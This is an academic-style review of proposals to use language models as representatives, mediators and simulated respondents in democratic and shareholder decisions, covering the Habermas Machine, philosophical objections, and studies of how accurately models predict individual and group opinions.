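Voting on a finished proposal is simpler than taking part in a discussion. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to train models for the harder task, using data from the Habermas Machine experiments. The models had to write a group member's criticism of the draft statement in that member's place.

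The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on criticisms by 1,828 people. The models received the question, the person's opinion and the draft, and learned to make the person's actual criticism as probable as possible. The researchers then tested them on 462 new people discussing new questions. The models still received each person's opinion on the question under discussion, so they only had to predict how that person would react to a draft, not the opinion itself.

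Jarrett and colleagues call an AI representative equivalent to a person if the decision process gives participants the same expected payoff with either one. They measure the largest difference in expected payoff between using the representative and using the real person, across all the decision procedures under consideration. They reasoned that copying a person's exact words is too strict a standard, because much of the wording has no effect on the decision, and also too lax, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

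In one example, a real participant supported some mandatory wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger fine-tuned model generated the same point in different words, which would count as good representation. The smaller one generated only praise for the draft, leaving out the participant's objection.

To estimate payoffs, the researchers fed the models' criticisms to the Habermas Machine and used a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement was significantly lower with criticisms from models without fine-tuning than with people's own criticisms. It fell little or not at all with the fine-tuned models, whether they replaced one member of the group or everyone. PaLM 2, a larger Google model used as a judge, also favored the results of the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model when the whole group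 was replaced, but no humans rated the results.

Replacing one person with a model is an easy test to pass, because the Habermas Machine tends to ignore criticisms that are out of line with the rest. The test would be even easier in a large election, where one vote among a million almost never changes the result. A representative that voted at random would leave the expected payoff of the person it represents almost unchanged, so it would be nearly outcome-equivalent to that person, even though they would hardly be satisfied with it. Outcome equivalence is more informative when models replace everyone, or when someone also checks the individual votes.

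Jarrett and colleagues want to use such models to try out decision procedures cheaply before testing the procedures on people. They do not propose letting the models make real decisions.

### Shareholders who do not vote

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI representatives cast real votes at company meetings. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing much about what they want. Some large managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, such as one that favours environmental goals. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, only 2 per cent of eligible investors signed up. Each policy is also a fixed bundle of positions, so an investor who supports climate measures except in the industry she works in will not find one that matches her views.

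Under the proposal, investors would answer questions about their values and explain their reasons, and a language model would estimate the probability that each investor would support a given resolution. The fund would weight these probabilities by the size of each investment and add them up. It could then split its votes in proportion to the estimated support or cast them all with the majority.

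The method of counting predicted votes can change how a fund votes. Suppose a fund votes with the majority of its three investors, who hold $55,000, $30,000 and $15,000 and have a 45, 90 and 80 per cent chance of supporting a resolution. If the fund weights these probabilities by holdings, support is 64 per cent and it votes in favour. If it first rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no, support drops to 45 per cent and it votes against. Fulay and colleagues allow either method.

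Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct their representative. Fulay and colleagues also hope that representatives will eventually vote as investors would if they had the time and knowledge to study each resolution. Such a representative would be harder to correct, because if it voted against an investor's wishes, she could not easily tell whether it had misunderstood her or had correctly predicted what she would think after a week of reading.

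The proposal has not yet been tried. Shareholder votes are an attractive test case because they are frequent, usually offer a simple choice, and already involve someone voting on the investor's behalf. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that people may disengage further if software votes for them, and that the law on who is responsible for such votes is unsettled. But most small investors hardly take part now, so even an imperfect representative could increase their influence.

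### How much to tell a representative

A representative can only be as good as the information it gets, and providing information takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used game theory to work out how much people would reveal. In their model, two people have positions on a line, and each has an AI representative that starts with the same guess about what people want. The more a person reveals, the closer the representative's estimate moves from this guess to the person's true position. The group decision is the average of the two estimates. Each person wants to minimise

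(own position − group decision)² + cost of revealing information.

The main result is that people on opposite sides of the AI's starting guess reveal more than people on the same side. Suppose the starting guess is 0, with one of the cost functions that Chen and colleagues use. If one person is at 3 and the other at −3, each reveals enough to move their representative eight-ninths of the way to their true position, because holding back would let the other pull the decision away. The decision is 0, the same as if they had met in person. If both are at 3, each relies partly on the other's effort, and the representatives move only two-thirds of the way, so the decision is 2 although both people wanted 3.

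The opponents' effort achieves nothing in this example. Had neither revealed anything, the decision would also have been 0, at no cost.

Chen and colleagues prove that the group's total dissatisfaction with the decision is never lower with representatives than with direct participation. Representatives can still be worthwhile if participating directly is enough of a burden. For the two people at 3, that burden must exceed about 2.1 per person to outweigh both the worse decision and the effort of informing the representatives.

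Nobody reveals everything in this model because it assumes that full disclosure is infinitely bad for the person disclosing. The model also lets people choose only how much to reveal. In reality they could exaggerate, which often benefits them when the decision is an average.

The free-riding problem gets worse in larger groups. If the model is extended beyond two people, with everyone at 3 and the effort of revealing information unchanged, nobody reveals anything in groups of 18 or more because each person has too little influence to make the effort worthwhile. This is also why small shareholders do not bother to vote. AI representatives would avoid the problem only if informing them were much easier than voting, or if they could learn from information people had already given for other purposes.

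### The comparison with absent voters

The case for AI representatives is strongest when the alternative is realistic. A well-informed citizen who studies every proposal would vote better than any model of her, but few people have the time. The actual alternatives are often an empty ballot or a politician who was elected on a bundle of promises. In the Brazilian data, the bundle rule's 71 per cent implies that left-leaning participants rejected Lula's proposal in nearly three out of ten choices between his proposals and others. A president who carried out his programme to the letter would have gone against his own supporters on those choices, and the models did better. (Politicians also negotiate and deal with the unexpected, which the experiment did not test.)

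*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) tested the comparison with absent voters using data from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund. The researchers used survey answers to identify voters who resembled typical abstainers, with weak digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots and had GPT-3.5 vote in their place. When it replaced more than half of the missing voters, the outcome moved significantly back towards the original result.

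The recovery was greatest under proportional rules such as equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The group outcome was also much more accurate than the individual ballots, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A conventional machine-learning model predicted the votes more accurately, so language models may not be the best tool for this. The "abstainers" in the experiment had actually voted, which let the researchers check the predictions, but people who really abstain may want different things.

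Errors cancel out only if they are reasonably balanced. Suppose 580 of 1,000 citizens support a proposal and 420 oppose it, but only 200 vote, 80 for and 120 against. The proposal fails even though most people want it. If AI representatives vote for the 500 supporters and 300 opponents who stayed at home, and are right 70 per cent of the time for both groups, the proposal passes by 520 votes to 480. If they are right for 95 per cent of the opponents but only 55 per cent of the supporters, their overall accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the proposal fails by 630 to 370, a wider margin than without them. The Brazilian models' lower accuracy for conservatives and people without degrees is therefore a serious problem, even if their average accuracy is good enough.

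## The case for keeping predicted preferences out of binding decisions

Better models might predict everyone's votes equally well, but some critics would still oppose using predictions to make decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what would be wrong with AI representatives even if they were accurate. They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions but could improve the public debate around those decisions.

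### Four tasks and six values

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that used language models to support democracy, mostly from the year or so after GPT-4 came out in early 2023. They found that the projects used the models for four tasks.

| Task | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Condensing the responses to a government consultation | Valuable if the summaries are faithful |
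| Aggregate | Writing and selecting statements, as Process 1 does | Unlikely to help much in real political conflicts |
| Represent | Voting as a particular person would | Worth an experiment, but a bad idea on first principles |
| Facilitate | Moderating an online discussion | Fairly harmless, with modest benefits |

They judged each task against six values that democratic institutions serve:

- **Equality:** all citizens have an equal right to contribute to the decisions that control political power.
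- **Authorisation:** those who exercise power have the public's permission and answer to it.
- **Participation:** taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.
- **Conciliation:** people with opposing interests find compromises, and the losers have a reason to accept defeat.
- **Transformation:** people change their views by engaging with those who disagree.
- **Collective intelligence:** the group makes better decisions by drawing on what its members know.

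Lazar and Manuali value the first three for their own sake and the other three for their results. All six matter more when a state uses force than when a company chooses how its chatbot behaves, and they acknowledge that many of the projects were meant only for choosing chatbot behavior.

Lazar and Manuali argue that a faithful summary of responses to a government consultation could serve all six values, since there are often more responses than staff can read. But equality and conciliation suffer if the summary leaves out a minority's warning that a policy will harm them, and collective intelligence suffers if it misses the one brilliant idea among thousands of responses. Current models are likely to fail in both ways because they tend to repeat common points and lose rare ones. Lazar and Manuali also hold models to a higher standard than civil servants, because different people's biases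 partly cancel out while a widely used model repeats the same bias everywhere. They still expect better models and tests to solve these problems.

Lazar and Manuali are lukewarm about facilitation for other reasons. They think deliberation suffers less from a shortage of moderators than from a shortage of people willing to give up their time, and they suspect that people compromise more readily in person. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), however, cites evidence that well-designed online discussions can achieve results comparable to those of in-person discussions.

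### AI representatives that work well

Politicians often represent their voters badly. Lazar and Manuali accept that an AI representative could be more faithful and take up less of a citizen's time. It could also promote equality, because people too busy to follow politics would count as much as everyone else.

Even if everyone has one AI representative, people whose representatives predict their votes more accurately have more influence. A representative that votes as its owner would 90 per cent of the time adds, on average, 0.8 of a vote to the owner's side (0.9 − 0.1). One that does so 60 per cent of the time adds 0.2, so its owner has a quarter of the influence. Better models would narrow this gap. An equal right to contribute also requires that people can correct their representatives, which depends more on the system's design than on the model.

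More accurate predictions do not replace participation. If taking part in politics is good for people, much as exercise is, they cannot get that benefit by having a model predict their preferences.

Defenders of predicted preferences reply that most people do not take part anyway. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents, about 12 per cent, voted on local projects in Aarau. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, presents delegation as a way to extend participation beyond the limits of human attention.

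This reply shows that representatives could make a result reflect more people's views, but the other 88 per cent of Aarau would still not be taking part. *Habermolt* similarly warns that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions while creating "the appearance of broad participation". The objection is therefore strong when a representative replaces a vote that someone would have cast, but weak when that person would not have voted.

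AI could also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberations that AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, though the study did not examine real AI outputs. Under liquid democracy, voters can pass their vote to another person they trust, who can pass it on again. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which this did worse than both having everyone vote and letting people abstain. Participants struggled to judge potential delegates, and the owners of AI representatives would have to make the same kind of judgment.

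One part of the objection from collective intelligence concerns Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains how a crowd can be wiser than its members. If a question has a right answer and each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 101 AI representatives run on the same model, and a flaw in the model makes all of them wrong on a fifth of all questions. On the other questions, each is independently right 75 per cent of the time. Each representative is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time.

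Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI representatives' thinking would vary as much as that of the people they represent. Better models would remove this worry, because a perfect representative would reproduce a person's judgment, including any mistakes.

The other part of the objection is that political competition before a vote can improve people's opinions. Political rivals have a reason to expose awkward facts, and people who disagree correct one another. Politicians and campaigners sometimes propose something new instead of a midpoint between existing opinions. Even a perfect prediction of today's opinions would leave out these improvements, because it treats opinions as fixed.

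Lazar and Manuali accept that representatives might recover some of these benefits by arguing with one another in a virtual political sphere. Leike's simulated deliberations would be a step toward this. The representatives could test one another's arguments, but they could not find out that the local hospital was turning patients away unless someone supplied that information.

### Does politics lack options?

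Fish and colleagues consider the ability to write new options one of the two main things that language models add to voting. Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics needs this ability, because they expect open debate to produce enough proposals and think the success of a compromise depends mostly on the interests at stake.

The UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, which Fish and colleagues use to show the need for new options, supports the critics. Norway had been in the single market since 1994 without belonging to the EU, so a middle option was already well known. Parliament left it off the ballot, and a language model would not have changed that.

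For small groups, however, GPT-4o often seemed to write better statements than the participants did. Fish and colleagues used their abortion survey to test this, having GPT-4o write statements for 1,000 random groups of four participants. They compared these with the four members' own statements, scoring each statement by the rating of the group's least satisfied member. A single GPT-4o statement beat all four human ones 61 per cent of the time, and the best of four attempts did so 79 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o had written no better than the participants, the figures would have been 20 and 50 per cent. The ratings were GPT-4o's own predictions, which makes the test less convincing, but real participants also preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators.

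Nobody had drafted compromises for these groups in advance, whereas parties and campaigns do this in a national debate. Lazar and Manuali are probably right about national politics, but a school board or a neighbourhood association may well lack a text that everyone can accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* names both as practical places to start.

In national politics, AI may even produce too many proposals. Citizens' initiatives let voters put laws on the ballot themselves. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to make these initiatives cheaper and more frequent, partly by automating the drafting. He fears that this will erode deliberation and weaken the groups that traditionally organise such campaigns.

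### Agreement through vagueness

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that generated statements win approval because they are too vague to disagree with. A better model would not necessarily help, because vagueness may be the most effective way to win approval. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair". Such a statement may attract high support, but an employer could not use it to set pay.

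Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, but it worked with groups of about five. The follow-up essay concedes that aiming for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

As a remedy, the essay suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could check the statement at every stage. But this process could hide minority objections. If 300 residents oppose a plan and are spread evenly, each table has three opponents. If the tables' statements leave them out, the next stage receives 100 statements in favour and no sign that anyone objected.

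Fish and colleagues have a more robust answer because they ask for several distinct statements. Balanced justified representation favours statements that fit particular groups closely over a compromise that everyone tolerates, and the slate on abortion contained positions that directly contradicted each other. When 100 people rated that slate, 16 rated their assigned statement below the top two levels. Lazar and Manuali misread this as 16 people seeing a significant divergence between the statements and the opinions behind them. These raters had not supplied the opinions, and 15 of the 16 still said that their statement captured their own view at least "well".

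A slate fails to settle the decision. A legislature that receives three statements in favour of legal abortion and one against still has to write a single law. The slate, the design that best protects against vagueness, therefore only informs a decision that someone else makes, much as the critics recommend.

Vagueness is also a problem in human negotiations. Antarctic diplomacy works by consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports that the final text can look the same whether a country supported a proposal, chose not to block it or bargained for a weaker version. It recommends that researchers study the drafts, amendments and reservations as well as the final text. Organisers of an AI-assisted process could publish similar records, including rejected drafts and participants' criticisms.

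They could also measure vagueness separately from approval. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a baseline in which a language model is prompted to rate a group's statement from 1 (extremely clear) to 7 (almost no clear position). Statements that balance several views get a 4 on this scale, so it might penalise an honest report that a group is divided.

Other critics object to the search for consensus itself. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises that work as showing that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each express a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around consensus. A critique in Communications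 of the ACM accepts the machine's statistical results but finds its view of deliberation too simple. The follow-up essay partly meets these objections by defining common ground broadly. A statement that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y would count, and could set the agenda for a later discussion.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that generated common ground would hold up in real politics, because most of the experiments involved open-minded volunteers with little to lose. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a harder case. From April to July 2024, amid the violence that followed 7 October 2023, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote statements and voted on one another's, first in three separate groups and then together. GPT-4 models rewrote the statements with the broadest support to make them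 clearer, experts reviewed the results, and the participants took a final vote. Each of the ten joint statements, five of them addressed to world leaders, won the support of at least 84 per cent on every side.

People can therefore find common ground even when the stakes are high. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for it, and their statements did not bind either government. It also helped that the model worked from ideas the participants had already endorsed. Enríquez and colleagues are comfortable with using AI to find agreement among people's own statements, but worry that using it to generate agreement could replace the deliberation that makes agreement valuable.

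### The indeterminate will of the people

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and then determines who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud ask why such a machine would be undemocratic if it really captured what people wanted. Part of their answer is that there is no complete, pre-existing will of the people for it to capture. They give three reasons:

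- Defensible voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, as the nine voters in the EU example showed.
- Preferences depend on how and where someone asks. A secret ballot protects people from pressure while a public one makes them answer for their choice, and if the results differ, neither is obviously the real will of the people.
- Philosophers do not agree on what a general will would be, even in principle.

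Better predictions would not remove this indeterminacy, because someone would still have to choose the voting rule and the way of asking.

Revel and Pénigaud accept that some accounts of public opinion are better than others. They call a good one a "reasonable representation", meaning that it responds to real changes in what people think, interprets them, and can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which travellers can use to find their way but not to decide where to go.

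This indeterminacy is a good reason for modesty, but it applies equally to elections, which also use one rule among many and record opinions on one particular day. Revel and Pénigaud recognise this, and they argue for binding votes and advisory predictions on other grounds, chiefly that people can understand a vote and hold someone responsible for what follows. Indeterminacy alone shows only that a prediction has no special authority to overrule an election.

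A further argument concerns the claim that a system captures the people's will perfectly. Suppose a government introduces a law and says it has used a model to establish what the people want. Opponents of the law are part of the people, so on this view they are resisting their own will. The government can then dismiss them as confused about what they want, instead of treating them as citizens whose objections need an answer.

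This move is harder for an elected government because everyone knows that representatives and voters can differ. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the political theorist Bernard Manin, who argued that representative government preserves a gap between the government and the governed. The gap lets the losing side argue that the government has misread the country and try to prove it at the next election. Revel and Pénigaud therefore worry more about a government that supposedly matches public opinion exactly than about one that fails to match it.

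The objection that predictions let people claim to know the people's will, unlike most objections to prediction, grows stronger as models improve, because the claim becomes more believable. But it concerns how people use a system, which organisers can influence. A slate of statements that shows disagreement is harder to present as the voice of a united people than a single consensus statement is. Publishing error rates would also help. The danger is not unique to AI, since politicians also claim more definite mandates than their elections gave them.

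### Advice instead of decisions

As an alternative, Revel and Pénigaud propose "AI Reflectors", which would help a public understand itself without deciding for it. The process would have two steps:

1. People answer an open question in their own words. A language model prompts them to reflect on their answers, and can offer facts, other people's experiences or opposing arguments.
2. A model combines all the answers into an account of what people agree on, where they cannot be reconciled, and why.

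The second step need not involve predicted ratings. Revel and Pénigaud think a table of numbers may represent a debate poorly, since it leaves out people's reasons. The account would gain authority only if people read it and recognised themselves in it.

They compare the idea with citizens' assemblies, in which typically only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited agree to take part. Reflectors could admit anyone and let participants challenge how the authorities had framed an issue. But people typing separately to a chatbot do not get to know one another or take joint responsibility for their proposals, as members of an assembly do.

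AI Reflectors are still a proposal, and their openness has drawbacks. Revel and Pénigaud rate them as less interpretable than generative social choice and worry that someone could hack them to steer the results. Without ratings, a neglected group also has no formal standard to appeal to.

A model that discusses people's opinions with them may change those opinions. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge this risk, and some evidence suggests that careful design can reduce it. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model asked participants to spell out the arguments for their views but added no information. The participants' positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions.

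Lazar and Manuali also see the best opportunities for language models in the informal public sphere, where people discuss politics without having to reach a decision. Models could moderate online discussions, rank social media posts in ways that discourage extremism, or explain government services to people who struggle with the national language. Forums like the ones they reviewed could help citizens find out what others think. Lazar and Manuali would keep models out of formal decisions because people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is simple, secure and open to challenge.

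Many developers already accept most of this argument. The essay on the Habermas Machine describes the machine's outputs as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated slate. If one of those statements gave a large enough group a legitimate complaint, the organisers could rerun the process or choose a slate that was fair according to the actual votes. The result would then be no worse than that of an ordinary vote on the participants' statements, even if the model were badly corrupted.

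This safeguard brings back much of the work that prediction was meant to save. With 100 participants and a slate of five, each person might have to rate 105 statements. Collecting ratings this way would be impossible with 10,000 participants, so the organisers would have to use a sample or go back to predictions.

The dispute is therefore with those who want AI representatives to cast binding votes, as Hidalgo does for citizens and Fulay and colleagues do for shareholders. But a government may treat even an advisory result as binding. The UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership had political but not legal force, yet ministers set out to act on it without an Act of Parliament. A government could treat a well-publicised prediction the same way. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that leaders might use such results to justify decisions they had already made.

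## How well models predict people's views on new questions

Lazar and Manuali would keep AI representatives out of formal decisions even if they worked perfectly. How well these representatives work depends on what the model has to predict. It may have to predict a population average, such as the share of Americans who support a wealth tax, or one person's answer. The hardest task is predicting answers on a subject unlike anything in the model's data.

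AI representatives and generative social choice require predictions of individual answers, not just the average that an opinion poll needs. An AI representative votes on behalf of one citizen, and a slate in generative social choice depends on which people like the same statement. Both also require predictions on new subjects, such as new bills and newly written statements.

### Right averages, wrong people

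Suppose 70 of 100 residents support a new bus lane and 30 oppose it. One model is given these totals but no information about the residents, so it picks 70 of them at random and labels them supporters. Another predicts that all 100 support it.

| | Random labels | "Everyone supports it" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support | 70% | 100% |
| Right about supporters | 49 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Right about opponents | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
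| Right overall | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The first model gets the average exactly right but is wrong about 42 people. It is wrong about opponents more often than supporters, because a random label usually matches the majority's opinion. The second model is right about more people even though it predicts that nobody is opposed, so a model can score higher on simple accuracy by ignoring minorities. With the random labels, Process 1 could still give the opponents their fair share of a slate, three of the ten statements, but 21 of the 30 people it matched to those statements would be supporters.

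*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated averages on the World Values Survey were moderately close to the real ones, about 0.4 standard deviations away. But the simulated respondents' answer patterns overlapped with those of their real counterparts only about 40 per cent of the time.

Totals also leave out which opinions go together. Suppose half of a town wants lower taxes and half wants longer library hours. If the same people want both, a statement calling for both could please half the town. If the two opinions are unrelated, it would please only a quarter. Polling each question separately would give the same results in both cases, but a fair slate might differ.

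Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether models get these combinations right. They had six language models play Americans with given demographic traits and answer 100 questions from each of two large surveys. For each real person, they measured the distance between that person's full set of answers and the closest simulated set. Their score is the distance within which 95 per cent of people had a match, divided by the same figure for matches between real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample matches people as closely as another sample of humans does.

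On the World Values Survey, the six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A crude program that drew each answer independently from the real totals scored 1.16, and a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the crude program and the statistical model to the same people they tested them on. The language models were also mostly small and used little or no reasoning. Larger models and more reasoning sometimes brought the score close to the crude program's or below it, but no setting beat the statistical model.

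### What a simulated public is worth

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. If V measures how much individual answers vary, a random sample of n people has an average squared error of V/n. A model with an average squared error of G is therefore as accurate as a sample of r = V/G people. On a question that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that misses both shares by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is as accurate as a sample of 24 people.

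One study tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 250 questions from polls in nine countries. The pollsters did the interviews in October and early November 2026, after training had finished on every model, so the training data could not have included the results. The least accurate model did about as well as a poll of 7 people, and the most accurate did about as well as a poll of 49, which is typically off by 7 points on a 60–40 question.

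Models got some misleadingly good results on older surveys. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running and much-cited American study, but only as informative as answers from 13 to 79 respondents on six other survey programmes. The model had probably seen the GSS results in training.

Across the older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and nobody can tell in advance which questions those will be. Consulting a second model doesn't help much, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. All 16 models combined were as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. These shared errors are also a reason to distrust any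 evaluation in which one language model grades another's slate.

Predictions improved when the prompt included real results from the same survey. On 246 questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents on its own, 45 when given the results of ten other questions from the survey, and about 50 when given half the survey. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped. The gains were largest when the prompt included the result of a closely related question, such as the popularity of another politician. The strongest models then became more than five times as valuable. Without a closely related question, four strong models gained 28 to 41 per cent. An organiser who already knows what people think about related questions can therefore expect much better predictions.

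The same is true of subgroups, such as young people or conservatives. The strongest model's predictions were as informative as asking 27 members of a group, or 163 when the model was given the overall result, because it predicted well how a group differs from everyone else. However, these were standard demographic and political groups, while the groups that BJR protects share an opinion and may have nothing else in common.

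Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, use known answers more systematically. Their system first has a language model play many different characters, and adds more where the existing ones all answer alike. It then searches for a small, weighted set of these characters whose combined answers reproduce the real survey totals on some of the questions, and uses the same weights to predict the totals on the rest.

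Across 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, the system's average squared error was 0.014, and each survey cost about 80 cents. The system beat both simple prompting and characters built from demographic data. But the questions it had to predict came from the same surveys as those used to set the weights, so they were moderately new at most. The characters also don't correspond to real people, and Wang and colleagues show that different sets of characters can fit the same totals. An ensemble like this might correctly predict that 60 per cent of a town would approve of a plan, but it could not identify which people would approve, so it can't be used for AI representatives or for matching people to statements.

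### Predicting one person

In an early attempt to predict individual views, in 2023, Small and colleagues gave a language model a Polis participant's earlier votes and a new comment, and used it to predict the missing vote. The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when the model put the chance of agreement at 90 per cent, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The model was at least 90 per cent confident in most cases.

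Good calibration doesn't show that a model can predict how individuals differ. If 70 per cent of residents support the bus lane, a model that gives every resident a 70 per cent chance of supporting it is perfectly calibrated. Small and colleagues warned that predictions might systematically misrepresent people whose mix of opinions doesn't match a common ideology. They wanted predicted votes to amplify what participants had said, and rejected replacing participants with simulations "on both ethical and performance grounds".

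The broadest test of individual prediction so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built digital twins of Americans who had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one person's answers. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to hiring algorithms, and asked the twins the same questions. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers had preregistered 164 outcomes for comparison.

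The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins perfectly predicted who scored higher than whom and 0 that they didn't predict it at all. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts had a correlation of 0.15, so the hundreds of other answers helped, but they barely reduced the size of the errors. On a seven-point scale, the full twins would be off by an average of 1.51 points, the demographic twins by 1.52, a model given no information about the person by 1.60, and random answers by 2.23.

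Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real person.
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers of the demographic twins.
- **Unequal representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
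- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew facts that their counterparts did not, and avoided some common errors of judgment.

One result suggests that earlier studies overstated the models' accuracy. People tend to stick with an option that has been preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but none in a new one. They had probably learned the published result in training, which would not help them predict views on a proposal nobody has studied. The correlations were also lower than average on political questions.

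Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, and organising the data better has made little difference. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rearranged the same kind of survey histories into a person's background, way of making decisions and values, which raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points on two small versions of GPT-5.4.

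### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each, about topics ranging from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants then took surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The table shows how often each kind of prediction matched a person's answers on the GSS.

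| Prediction based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts alone, a strong 2026 model did barely better than predicting the most common answer every time. The interview and survey data added more than 12 points. Memorised GSS results cannot explain that gain, because national totals don't reveal which participant gave which answer.

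The extra information also reduced the distortions. Simulations based on demographics agreed more often with a generic simulation than with the real person, as Peng and colleagues had found, but those based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person. The accuracy gap between ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which equals the gap in how consistently those groups answered the same questions two weeks apart. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

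Simulated people's attitudes are still more predictable from their politics than real people's are. The average correlation between an attitude and general political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the best prompted ones. A system that relies on simulated people to find common ground may therefore underestimate how many conservatives would accept a proposal from the left.

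The simulations were poor at predicting people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28), while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Interviews seem to be a better guide to what people believe than to what they do when they have something to lose, as they do in many political decisions.

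The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Park and colleagues removed questions that the interview or the other survey questions had already covered, but the remaining ones were still closely related to that material. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of them and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tried to predict reactions to new experiments from answers mostly about personality and cognitive ability, which were much less closely related to what they were predicting. They also used older models, so part of the difference may be due to progress since then.

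Gallup is working with Simile, a company that grew out of the interview research. In a pilot, simulated totals came close to those from Gallup's real panel, particularly on questions near the topics of the original interviews. Gallup now plans to measure how accuracy declines as questions get further from those topics.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

Elections let researchers test predictions against a result that cannot be in a model's training data. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated one week of polling for the 2026 US House elections. The simulated voters were given biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, while the polling average had them 8.7 points ahead. The researchers saw this as a sign of left-wing bias.

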